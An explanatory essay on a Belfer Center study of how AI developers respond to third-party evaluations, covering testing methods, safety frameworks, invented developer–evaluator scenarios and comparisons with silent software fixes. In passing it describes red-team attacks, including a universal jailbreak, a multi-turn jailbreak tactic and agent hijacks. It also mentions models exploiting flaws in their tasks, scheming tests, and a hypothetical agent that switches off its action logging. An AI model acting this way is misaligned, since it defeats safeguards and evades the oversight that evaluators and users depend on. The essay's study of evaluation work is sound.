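# The Belfer Center's analysis of how AI companies respond to third-party evaluations

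## Third-party evaluations and what is meant to follow from them

Government institutes, universities, research organisations and security firms test the most capable AI models and publish reports on the dangers they find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined whether AI companies act on those reports. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

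A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its developer is the company that trains and releases it. A third-party evaluation is a test or review of a model by an evaluator outside that company. Developers do most of the evaluation themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, and classed 68% of the evaluations as internal.

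Internal and external evaluators often use the same methods, but they differ in who picks the question and who has a stake in the answer. An in-house team can examine almost anything, including models that nobody outside has seen, but it works for a company that wants to release a product. An outside evaluator has less to lose from a bad result but usually has less access. Outside evaluators also vary in how independent they are. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

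### What a test involves

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave an early account of its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The least laborious method uses automated question sets, with other AI models grading the answers against rubrics written by experts. The institute also gives models multi-step tasks, often "capture the flag" exercises where the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. The most laborious method compares people who can use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine, and measures how much better the first group does. Automated testing and reporting take a week or two. If a result is worrying, the institute does the manual work, which can take several weeks more.

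A finding is a distinct result in an evaluation report, which may contain several. Each finding concerns a model in a particular set-up, and the set-up can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI hacking test in which the evaluators raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Results can also overstate a model's ability. The evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. A developer that disputes a finding may well have a valid objection, but it may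 also just prefer a more flattering set-up.

### Who the evaluators are

Governments run some of the evaluators, including UK AISI, which recently tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against misuse for hacking. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards across many different requests. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a testing partnership with US CAISI. State evaluators can draw on national security information when they decide what counts as a dangerous answer, an advantage that is hard to copy.

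Independent research organisations form another group. METR, a non-profit, specialises in testing what models can do on their own over long tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

University groups mostly test models that are already on the market. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for instance, runs many companies' models through the same agent tasks and publishes the scores and costs.

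Commercial testers sell their expertise, and the difference between evaluating a company and working for it can be small. The security firm Irregular assessed GPT-5 and published its report after OpenAI had reviewed it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, joined OpenAI's 2026 programme with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

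### When they test, and how much they see

Testing before release needs the developer's help, because nobody else has the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of the model, including some with fewer safeguards, so that they could test its underlying capabilities. Several teams could also read the model's written reasoning. In exchange, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Testing at this stage lets a developer fix a flaw before any customer encounters it.

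After release, anyone with an account can test a model without asking the developer. These evaluators have no obligations to the developer, but they see only what customers see, and any flaw they find is already in a product people are using. Developers help with some testing after release. Since May 2025, UK AISI has been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse with in-depth access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI describes this as an ongoing collaboration that is not tied to any one launch.

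Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator see the model's inputs and outputs, white-box access lets them examine its internals, and grey-box access falls between the two. Charnock and colleagues add that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time, which weakens the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term "auditing" for third-party checks of a developer's safety claims that draw on non-public information.

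### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve by December 2025. In most of them, the developer names a threat, such as help with biological weapons, defines the capability that would make the threat real, and tests whether the model has it. If it does, the developer commits to mitigations, which are changes that lower the risk, such as retraining the model, adding a safeguard, or restricting who gets access. All twelve frameworks provided for mitigations at deployment, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

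Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model counts as "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. In these frameworks generally, the developer writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still define the thresholds.

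The threshold for action can also be very high. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserved the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Still, an outside evaluator can correctly report a serious problem that the framework does not oblige the company to act on.

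A reader would look in system cards to find out what happened after an evaluation. Developers publish a system card with each model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied, and OpenAI's also summarize outside evaluations. But because a system card is written for the model's launch, a finding that arrives three months later has no obvious place in it.

### What the industry wants from outsiders

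The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, describes three functions of outside testing in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work. It may rerun tests, usually those with results that were surprising or close to a threshold. It may check whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether a quiz on pathogens is evidence of the ability to build a weapon or only of general knowledge of microbiology. Or it may review the whole argument that the test results show a model is safe enough, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Developers increasingly write that argument down as a "safety case", and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases at every stage from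 training to release.

Robustness means that the outside evaluator uses its own methods. The Forum's examples are METR's long tasks and Apollo's tests for scheming, and deliberate attacks on safeguards also belong in this category. The Forum reports from such attacks that safety training often changes a model only shallowly, and that safeguards that stop a direct request may fail against an indirect one.

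In supplementation, outside experts help a developer with its own testing. For example, a developer without enough biologists brings in outside biologists to design tests for its internal use. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise and capacity. Such work may make a model safer, but it gives the public little to check.

The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal processes, and that the practices it describes are not standards, because none yet exist. It wants assessors to produce recommendations that a developer can act on. It lists rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security as the key elements of an effective assessment, but does not include a duty on the developer to respond to the findings. UK AISI also saw its role as limited, because it judged the science too young for an evaluator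 to certify any system as safe. It hoped instead that developers would strengthen their safeguards in response to specific feedback.

### From finding to repair

That hope implies a sequence in which the evaluator reports a flaw, the developer judges how serious it is and mitigates it, someone tests again, and the result becomes public. An example with two invented organizations shows who decides at each step. Suppose a developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model and has invited an evaluator, the Harrow Group, to attack the model's safeguards.

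Harrow writes 50 requests for help with breaking into computers. The model refuses 48 of them when asked outright. When Harrow spreads each request over a long conversation, the model helps with 31. Harrow decides what goes into its report, but under its contract Larkfield sees the report first. Real arrangements look similar. Constantin reported that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 would give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes. An evaluator that had tested a released model without Larkfield's help could choose to give the same notice or publish immediately.

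Larkfield alone now judges how severe the finding is. Its framework requires strong safeguards only for models above a certain level of hacking skill, and its own tests put this model just below that level. If those tests are right, the finding is a minor problem. Harrow thinks they gave the model too small a budget and that its true level is higher. It can argue this with Larkfield, but it has no one to appeal to. Some real evaluators can appeal. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. The disagreements listed are about access, redactions and other conditions of the work, and OpenAI still decides how seriously to take a finding.

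Suppose Larkfield decides to act. It could retrain the model, delay the release, or limit the riskier features to customers it has vetted. It picks the cheapest option that looks adequate, a filter that reads the whole conversation instead of only the latest message. It could also have accepted the risk and released the model unchanged without breaking any promise, because it had judged the model to be under the threshold.

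Larkfield then retests the model to check whether the flaw is still there. It reruns Harrow's 50 requests, and the model helps with 4. Larkfield could stop there, with a number many readers would find reassuring, but it invites Harrow back for three days. Harrow writes 50 new requests that use the same tactic, and the model helps with 22. The filter had learned to block the old requests better than it had learned to block the tactic. Harrow could find this out before release only because Larkfield let it in again. After release, Harrow could have run a similar test from an ordinary account if it had the money and staff time.

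Publication is the step that contracts cover in the most detail. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require assessors who test models before launch to submit their publications for written approval, which the company says is a check on confidentiality and accuracy. Its newer agreements are more specific. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the company's statement that no standards exist yet for evaluators who work inside a developer, so each agreement sets its own terms on these points.

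Harrow publishes both rounds of results, as its contract allows. Larkfield reports in its own system card that it worked with external testers and strengthened its protections against misuse for hacking, but it does not mention Harrow, the long conversations or the 22 requests. The Belfer Center counts a response only if the company has published a specific mitigation and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Larkfield did change its safeguards because of what Harrow found, but by that rule it made no documented response.

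## What the Belfer Center counted and found

The rule would have applied to Larkfield's case only after several rounds of sorting. Casper and three co-authors began with 449 evaluation reports, split them into individual findings, and kept those that described a serious danger in a known model. For each one, they looked for anything the company had published about fixing the problem. They used only public evidence, and the Belfer Center published the results on 18 November 2026.

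### Who did the study

The Belfer Center is a research centre for science and international affairs at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school. It lists the study under its Technical AI Governance Research (TAIGR) Lab, which Casper leads with Anka Reuel. On the Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page, the lab says it develops ways to evaluate AI, studies AI's effects, and examines which governance interventions work and why. Outside testing is one of those interventions, and the study examines what happens after it.

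The lab had already compared companies' accounts of how people use AI with outside evidence. Its AI Observatory draws on 85,633 conversational turns from seven datasets that people agreed to share. The researchers found that companies' own usage reports lean towards work. Anthropic's method would have filtered out 48% of the conversations in the Observatory's data.

Casper, the study's first-listed author, is a computer scientist who, according to Harvard Kennedy School, did a research residency with UK AISI, a government institute that does this kind of testing, before joining the faculty. That experience is useful for reading hundreds of evaluation reports, but it may also be a reason to want companies to take them more seriously. The study suggests that most of the evaluators' serious findings had no visible effect on the companies, so it would be a stretch to call the result self-serving.

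### From reports to significant risks

Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026, at an average of nearly eleven a month. The study does not cover anything an evaluator told a developer only in confidence.

| Stage | Number | Relation to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | about 2.5 per report |
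| Adverse findings | 211 | 18.8% of findings |
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | 84.8% of adverse findings |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate documented response | 154 | 86.0% of significant-risk findings |

The Belfer Center made its biggest cut when it selected the adverse findings. To qualify, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that may pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

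A hypothetical example shows what this excludes. Suppose a university group tests a model called Alder and reports that it solves 62% of a set of programming problems, costs twice as much to run as a rival, makes frequent mistakes about tax law, and gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus in 30 of 100 attempts. Of these four findings, probably only the one about the virus is adverse. The mistakes about tax law could cost people money, but safety frameworks deal with much larger harms. If the group had withheld the model's name, it would have been reasonable to exclude the virus result too, because nobody could have looked up what the company did about it.

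The 909 findings excluded at this point could include reassuring results and plain measurements of ability, but also theoretical arguments and harms that the frameworks do not cover. If each finding belongs to a single report, the 211 adverse findings came from at most 211 reports, so at least 238 reports, more than half, had none.

The authors took their idea of danger from frameworks that developers wrote, so a company cannot easily reply that outsiders are worrying about something it never considered dangerous. This standard fits the earliest findings less well. The study period opens six months before companies began publishing frameworks, so the authors could only have judged findings from those months by standards that came later.

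The Belfer Center then applied significant-risk criteria, which it describes as predefined. Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to adjust them, even unconsciously, to produce a striking number. This step removed far fewer findings than the previous one. If the 179 findings that met the criteria are a subset of the 211 adverse findings, as the order of the steps implies, it removed only 32.

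Those 32 could not have changed the overall result much. The share of all adverse findings without a proper response would have been 73% if companies had responded properly to all of them, and 88% if they had responded to none. The headline figure of 86% therefore depends much more on what the Belfer Center classed as adverse, and on what it accepted as a response, than on where it drew the line for significant risk.

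### What counts as a response

The Belfer Center looked for a "specific and proportionate publicly documented company response" to each significant-risk finding. A mitigation qualifies only if the company attributes it to the finding, as Larkfield's case showed.

The company has to identify a specific change. Saying it has "strengthened its protections" is not enough, since a reader cannot tell what is different. As the definition is worded, a rebuttal is not enough either. A company might publish a detailed argument that the evaluator used an unrealistic set-up. Most people would call that a response, but it would not count as one under this definition, even if the argument were right, because the company would have mitigated nothing.

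"Proportionate" means the change has to match the size of the problem. Suppose an evaluator finds a universal jailbreak and the company blocks only the exact wording the evaluator used. That mitigation is specific but weak, because an attacker can rephrase the prompt. Whoever classifies the company's response has to use a good deal of judgement in applying this part of the definition.

The company itself has to document its response publicly. If Harrow had written in its own report that Larkfield fixed the flaw before release, but Larkfield had published nothing, Larkfield would still have no documented response. Harrow's account might be more reliable, but the study covers only what companies themselves publish.

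Finally, the company has to attribute the change to the finding. Developers change their models and safeguards all the time, so without attribution, a researcher who notices a new filter has to guess whether it came from an outside report, the company's own tests or a customer's complaint. The drawback is that Larkfield gets no credit for its filter.

Three more invented findings show how the coding would go:

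- A government institute reports that Larkfield's model refuses dangerous biology questions in English but answers many of them in Swahili. Larkfield publishes a post that credits the institute and explains that it has retrained the model to refuse such questions in 40 more languages. This counts as a response. It would count even if nobody ever checked whether the retraining worked, because the definition does not require a retest.
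- An evaluation firm reports that an AI agent from another developer, Pendry, sometimes switches off the software that records its actions. Pendry thanks the firm by name and promises that the finding will inform its research. The attribution is clear, but Pendry has not announced any mitigation, so this does not count.
- A university group shows that customers can strip the safeguards from a model by retraining it through a service that the developer, Calloway, sells. Calloway credits the group and adds a clause to its terms of use that forbids the practice. A coder would probably reject this as out of proportion, since people who want a model without safeguards are unlikely to be put off by the terms of use. If Calloway had limited the service to customers it had vetted, the response would very likely count.

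Two careful coders could disagree about how to classify Calloway's new clause. The study's abstract does not define "proportionate", list the significant-risk criteria, break the results down by developer or evaluator, provide the underlying data, or describe any check on whether coders agreed.

### How often companies responded

Companies gave 25 of the significant-risk findings, or 14.0%, a response that met the definition. A few coding mistakes would not change the result that most of these findings lacked one. The Belfer Center would have to have overlooked 65 qualifying responses, more than twice as many as it found, for findings with a response to outnumber those without. A bigger concern is that companies may generally fix problems without explaining why, in which case the count could miss any number of real repairs.

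The 86% is the share of findings that went without a response, not the share of companies, models or reports. A report with ten significant-risk findings counts ten times as much as a report with one, so a company that ignores all ten adds ten missing responses to the total.

The 154 findings that received no response could be concentrated mostly at one company or spread evenly across developers, and the difference could matter a lot. If one developer accounted for 100 of the 179 findings and responded to none, the others would have responded to 25 of 79, or nearly a third. That would still be a poor record, but it would point to one very unresponsive company as well as a wider weakness in the industry. If every developer had responded to about one finding in seven, it would be much harder to blame any one company.

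### How often governments used the findings

The Belfer Center also looked for policy uptake, meaning a documented use of a finding by a government or other public authority. It found uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19.0%. Only one of those cases involved binding action.

This 19% doesn't show that governments paid more attention than companies, whose figure was 14%, because the two percentages have different bases. The policy figure covers all 211 adverse findings, while the company figure covers only the 179 significant ones. The criteria also differ. A company's response counted only if the company made a specific change, while 39 of the 40 cases of policy uptake involved no binding action.

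At most 40 of the 154 significant-risk findings without a qualifying company response can have had policy uptake. That leaves at least 114 of the 179 significant-risk findings (64%) for which the Belfer Center found neither a qualifying company response nor a documented use by a public authority. The true number is higher if any of the 40 findings with policy uptake also received a qualifying company response, or were among the 32 that missed the significant-risk criteria.

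### What the authors conclude

Based on the available information, the Belfer Center found "limited public evidence that frontier AI developers consistently respond" to third-party findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. Developers may have done more in private. The 25 qualifying responses do not contradict this conclusion, because it is about consistency. They show that a company can publish a specific change and credit the outsider who prompted it, but in most cases companies did not.

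The paper's conclusion sets a stricter standard for verification than its definition of a response does. Under that definition, Larkfield's retraining in 40 languages would count as a success based on the company's own announcement. The 25 successes are therefore findings for which a company announced a suitable mitigation, and people outside the companies may have confirmed fewer fixes.

The Belfer Center's analysis recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. The invented dispute between Harrow and Larkfield illustrates what each might change. With a right of access, Harrow would not have needed Larkfield's permission to return for three days. A duty to respond would have obliged Larkfield to answer the finding publicly, even if only to argue that its model was below the threshold. Remediation means fixing the problem, which Larkfield was free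 not to do. Verification would have made Harrow's second test a normal part of the process, and follow-up would have required someone to return to the 22 requests that the model still helped with.

Access is first on the list, and the other four are hard to carry out without it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies control the data, logs and models, so they can largely dictate what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted. Businesses that build on these models rarely have the developer information they need to evaluate a model in their own setting.

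Rules that mention access without defining it may leave disputes unresolved. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means. A developer and an evaluator could both cite the code and still disagree about whether three days with a finished model is enough.

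The Belfer Center's analysis says that such mechanisms "could" make companies respond more consistently. This caution is fair, because its count is evidence that visible responses are rare but cannot show how companies would behave under a duty to respond. For that part of the argument, the analysis draws on established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance.

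## What a missing public response can and cannot show

The Belfer Center found documented responses to 14.0% of the significant-risk findings. A company that ignores a finding leaves the same public record as one that fixes the flaw without telling anyone, so estimating how many findings companies ignored requires knowing how often developers publish their fixes.

Let f be the share of findings that developers fixed, and let d be the share of those fixes that they published and attributed to the finding. If every documented response was a genuine fix, then f × d = 14.0%, so f = 14.0% / d.

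| Share of fixes published and attributed (d) | Share of findings fixed (f) | Findings fixed, out of 179 | Fixes with no documented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 25 | 0 |
| 50% | 28% | 50 | 25 |
| 25% | 56% | 100 | 75 |
| 14% | 100% | 179 | 154 |

The count fits every row equally well. The share of fixes that developers publish and attribute, d, can't be below 14%, since developers would then have fixed more findings than there were. Developers fixed most of the findings if d is below about 28%, and left most of them unfixed if it is above that.

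Even a fairly open company can have a low d. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier examples, announces half of its fixes and credits the outside evaluator in half of those announcements. Then d is 25%, and Larkfield has fixed four times as many findings as the study would count.

To measure d, a researcher needs a list of fixes that doesn't depend on the company's announcements. Reviewers with confidential access, such as the auditors that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, could compile one from internal records. If evaluators still had access to the models, they could also estimate f directly by retesting a random sample of the 154 flaws without a documented response. A sample of 50 would give the share still present to within about 11 percentage points.

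Evaluators could also keep their own records. Anthropic (2026) does this for the flaws that its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 patches, some of which came without a public advisory. For each flaw it first publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets readers check later that nobody has altered the details.

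Even this ledger isn't enough to calculate d. Anthropic counts 733 identifiers issued for its findings, but a flaw can have two identifiers or receive one before anyone has patched it, and some identifiers aren't public yet. The records can also differ. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared an earlier version of the ledger with Anthropic's own summary and found 202 fixed flaws in one and 421 in the other.

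### Silent fixes in software

Software security is the nearest field with data on unpublished fixes. Its public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each listed flaw a unique identifier, so researchers can compare fixes with the catalogue.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 catalogued security flaws in Maven, a system for distributing Java code. For 57% of them, the fix came with public information about the flaw, such as a linked bug report. For the other 43%, developers changed the code without any sign that the change concerned security. If d were 57% for AI companies, they would have fixed about 25% of the Belfer Center's findings.

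That 57% probably overstates how open software developers are. All 832 flaws were drawn from the catalogue, so the sample omits fixes that nobody ever disclosed. Projects that fixed some flaws openly and others silently accounted for 59% of the flaws, so a developer's openness about one flaw is a poor guide to how it handled another.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, provides something close to a natural experiment. In February 2024, the kernel's developers took over assigning CVE numbers to flaws in the kernel. According to *Linux CVE workgroup* (Melotti, 2025), the number assigned rose from about 20 a month to about 60 a week, a thirteenfold increase. If developers were fixing flaws at the same rate before and after the change, the old system had recorded about 8% of the fixes.

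The real share was probably higher, because the new team uses a generous standard. It said in a statement on the Linux news site LWN that it gives a number to any issue that might have security consequences, so some of the new entries are surely ordinary bugs.

The team also went back and assigned CVE numbers to old fixes. In May 2024, Coopersmith (2024) relayed figures in *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* showing 43 numbers assigned so far for 2022. When the team reached its 10,000th number, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, gave a count of 2,041 for flaws fixed in 2022. Those fixes were already in the code, so someone who judged the developers by their CVE records would have seen an enormous improvement when only the records had changed.

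Companies also say little publicly about flaws that outsiders report to them. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, collected 124,172 publicly listed reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people who find flaws in their systems. The companies disclosed only about 9% of the reports. This figure corresponds to the Belfer Center's 14%, not to d, because the total includes reports that gave the company nothing to fix. Few people in security would conclude that companies had ignored the other 91%.

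Sometimes there is direct evidence that a flaw was fixed without a public response. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 reports of flaws that never received a CVE number. In 51 of them (20.4%), someone stated that a fix existed, and 175 had no explanation. If the same share applied to the 154 findings without a documented response, developers would have fixed about 31 of them silently, and f would be 31%. Because so many reports had no explanation, f could be much higher.

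Cloud services are probably the closest parallel to AI models, since the provider runs the software and can fix it without the customer doing anything. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. The CVE programme's rules had encouraged this. A 2019 rule, cited in Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022), allowed a cloud flaw to receive a CVE number only if customers or other companies needed to act. For fixes that required nothing from anyone else, d must have been close to zero. In 2024 Microsoft began to publish critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act.

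AI companies have responded similarly to at least some security flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three companies' AI coding tools. Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, though Anthropic did revise a security section in its documentation. The payments show that the companies took the reports seriously enough to reward them, but not that anyone fixed the tools.

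Google published a figure relevant to f in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, reporting that about one in six of more than 140 bug reports on its generative AI products led to a mitigation. If developers had fixed only one in six of the Belfer Center's findings, d would be about 84% and there would be few silent fixes. But anyone can send Google a bug report, however trivial or mistaken, whereas the Belfer Center had already screened its findings for significant risk, so companies would hopefully fix a larger share of them.

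### How far the comparison carries over

The software figures range from under 10% to 57%. They make silent fixing a serious possibility, but because they fall on both sides of the 28% threshold, they can't show whether AI developers fixed most of the findings. The kernel's 8% can't apply to the Belfer Center's sample because it is below the minimum of 14%.

The value of d may well be higher for these findings than for ordinary software flaws, because the evaluator has already published the problem and named the model or its developer. The public doesn't hear about most software flaws until the developer or the finder discloses them. Once a problem is public, a developer that has fixed it gains less by staying silent and could improve its reputation by announcing the fix.

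Other differences point towards a lower d. Someone other than the developer can create a CVE entry, but a documented response has to come from the developer. AI developers also lack an established system for disclosing this kind of flaw, as The Next Web notes for AI agents. Outsiders can look for silent fixes in open-source code, and *Fixseeker* (2025) presents a tool that searches code changes for them, but they can't do this with a model whose internals are private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension when evaluators need access to such a system.

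My own expectation would be that the second set of differences matters more, but a guess about d is still a guess about f.

### Other sources of error

Unpublished fixes are the largest uncertainty, but several smaller uncertainties affect the 14.0% figure itself. Moving ten findings from one category to the other changes that figure by 5.6 percentage points.

Unclear attribution can make developers look less responsive than they were, as in the case of Larkfield's uncredited filter. Duplicate findings could have a similar effect. If three evaluators report the same jailbreak and the company fixes it but credits only one of them, the other two findings appear unanswered unless the coders merged them.

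Recent findings also had little time to attract a response. The latest reports appeared less than four months before the study did. Anthropic says the convention in software is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites Kroah-Hartman's estimate that kernel flaws received CVE numbers an average of 100 days after they were fixed. Excluding recent findings would probably change the Belfer Center's overall figure only modestly. If the significant-risk findings were spread evenly over the 42 months, about 13 would come from the last three. Leaving out those 13 would raise the figure only to 15.1%, even if none had received a response. It would rise further if the findings were concentrated in 2026.

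Fixes that were coming anyway can make outside evaluations look more influential than they were. A company might credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and the study would record a response that the evaluation did not cause. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Even when a company doesn't respond publicly, a flaw may disappear because the company replaced the whole model, which counts towards f but isn't evidence that anyone read the report.

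Counting announced fixes that don't work also makes the developers look better than they should. If 5 of the 25 documented responses had failed, the product of f and d would be 11.2%, and every estimate of f in the table would fall by a fifth.

The result could be too high or too low, depending on how strictly the coders judged what was "proportionate". Missed reports could also skew it in either direction. A search is most likely to miss obscure reports, which companies may have overlooked too, and including them would lower the response rate. It also misses private evaluations, and including those could raise the rate, because the company may have worked closely with the evaluator and fixed a good deal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* notes a similar limit in its map of the field, which contains only what evaluators and funders disclose.

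Findings from the same report are not independent, so long reports lower the response rate if companies tend to ignore them entirely and raise it if companies tend to answer them point by point.

A conventional margin of error treats the findings as independent draws from a larger population, which is one reason to distrust it here. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 90% for 154 out of 179. If the findings came in pairs that always received the same treatment, the effective sample would be half as large and the interval would widen to about 77% to 92%.

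More fundamentally, the Belfer Center didn't draw a random sample. It tried to collect all the relevant public reports, so there is no sampling error to estimate for the findings it collected. The interval also doesn't account for coding mistakes, missed reports or unannounced fixes, so it doesn't show that companies neglected at least 80% of the findings.

### Why a developer might say nothing

Security is the most defensible reason for a developer not to respond publicly, because a detailed account of a fix can help attackers find systems without it. According to *Fixseeker*, software disclosure guidelines advise developers not to mention security in the notes that accompany a fix. This argument is weaker for the Belfer Center's findings, because the evaluator had already published a report. It is also weaker once a developer has updated a model on its own servers, since the update reaches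 every customer at once. It still has some force if the same attack works on other companies' models, or if the report left out details an attacker would need.

Legal exposure is a less attractive but understandable reason for not announcing a fix. An announcement confirms that the flaw existed and reveals something about when the company knew. Wachs notes that publicity about a flaw can create regulatory problems for a company and damage its reputation, while disclosure mostly benefits other people. A company acting in its own interest will therefore publish less than would be best for everyone.

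A developer may also not know which change fixed a problem. If it retrains a model on examples from its own testers, outside reports and customer complaints, and the flaw disappears, crediting one evaluator would be partly guesswork. But the developer could still rerun the evaluator's test and publish the results from before and after the retraining, which would be more useful to outsiders than an acknowledgement.

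The main reply to all three reasons is that other people can't rely on a repair they can't verify. *Fixseeker* gives the example of a critical kernel flaw that developers fixed in March 2017 but did not disclose until September. Users who hadn't updated were exposed for six months without knowing it. In Guan's case, people who stayed on older versions of the coding tools also had no advisory to warn them.

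A developer may also sincerely announce a fix that is incomplete. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined kernel patches that only partly fixed a flaw and needed a second patch. Most were fairly small changes to public code. A change to a model's training is much harder to inspect, so it would be optimistic to assume that developers get those changes right more often.

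### Neglect and accountability

The claim that developers neglected most of the findings is true only if d is above 28%. The Belfer Center's count can't show whether it is, and the software evidence doesn't settle the question. Treating all 154 findings as unrepaired dangers assumes that d is 100%, and no field discussed here has a value close to that.

The claim about public accountability does not depend on the value of d. For most of these findings, a customer or regulator could not find a documented response from the company, and that would be true even if the company had quickly fixed the flaw.

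A defender of the companies could argue that they fixed nearly every problem privately. That is consistent with the figures only if developers left about six out of every seven fixes unpublished or unattributed. The more fixes they handled this way, the less they neglected the problems, but the less accountable they were to the public.

The kernel example shows why repeating the count could mislead. If a new law required developers to document their responses, the 14% could rise sharply within a year just because companies had started writing down what they were already doing. To distinguish this from an increase in actual repairs, researchers would need to measure f and d separately, both before and after the law.

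## Case reports of what developers did after a finding

Case reports can trace a single flaw from the test that exposed it to its repair, which a count of public responses can't. A few include details about access, timing and retesting. In the best-documented cases, the developer had invited the evaluators to do the testing.

### OpenAI's agent and its biology safeguards

In July 2025 a team from US CAISI, the American government's testing centre, attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. OpenAI had given the team early access so that it could learn how the system worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session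 and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

CAISI first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. After further analysis, the team built a complete attack that worked about half the time. If it had stopped earlier, it would have reported two apparently harmless bugs, and OpenAI could reasonably have given them low priority.

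CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Users were exposed for longer, though probably only for weeks, since OpenAI had released the product that same month. OpenAI does not describe the fix or mention a second attempt by CAISI to break in. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice from CAISI's parent agency, endorsed the companies' accounts of "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to those accounts for details.

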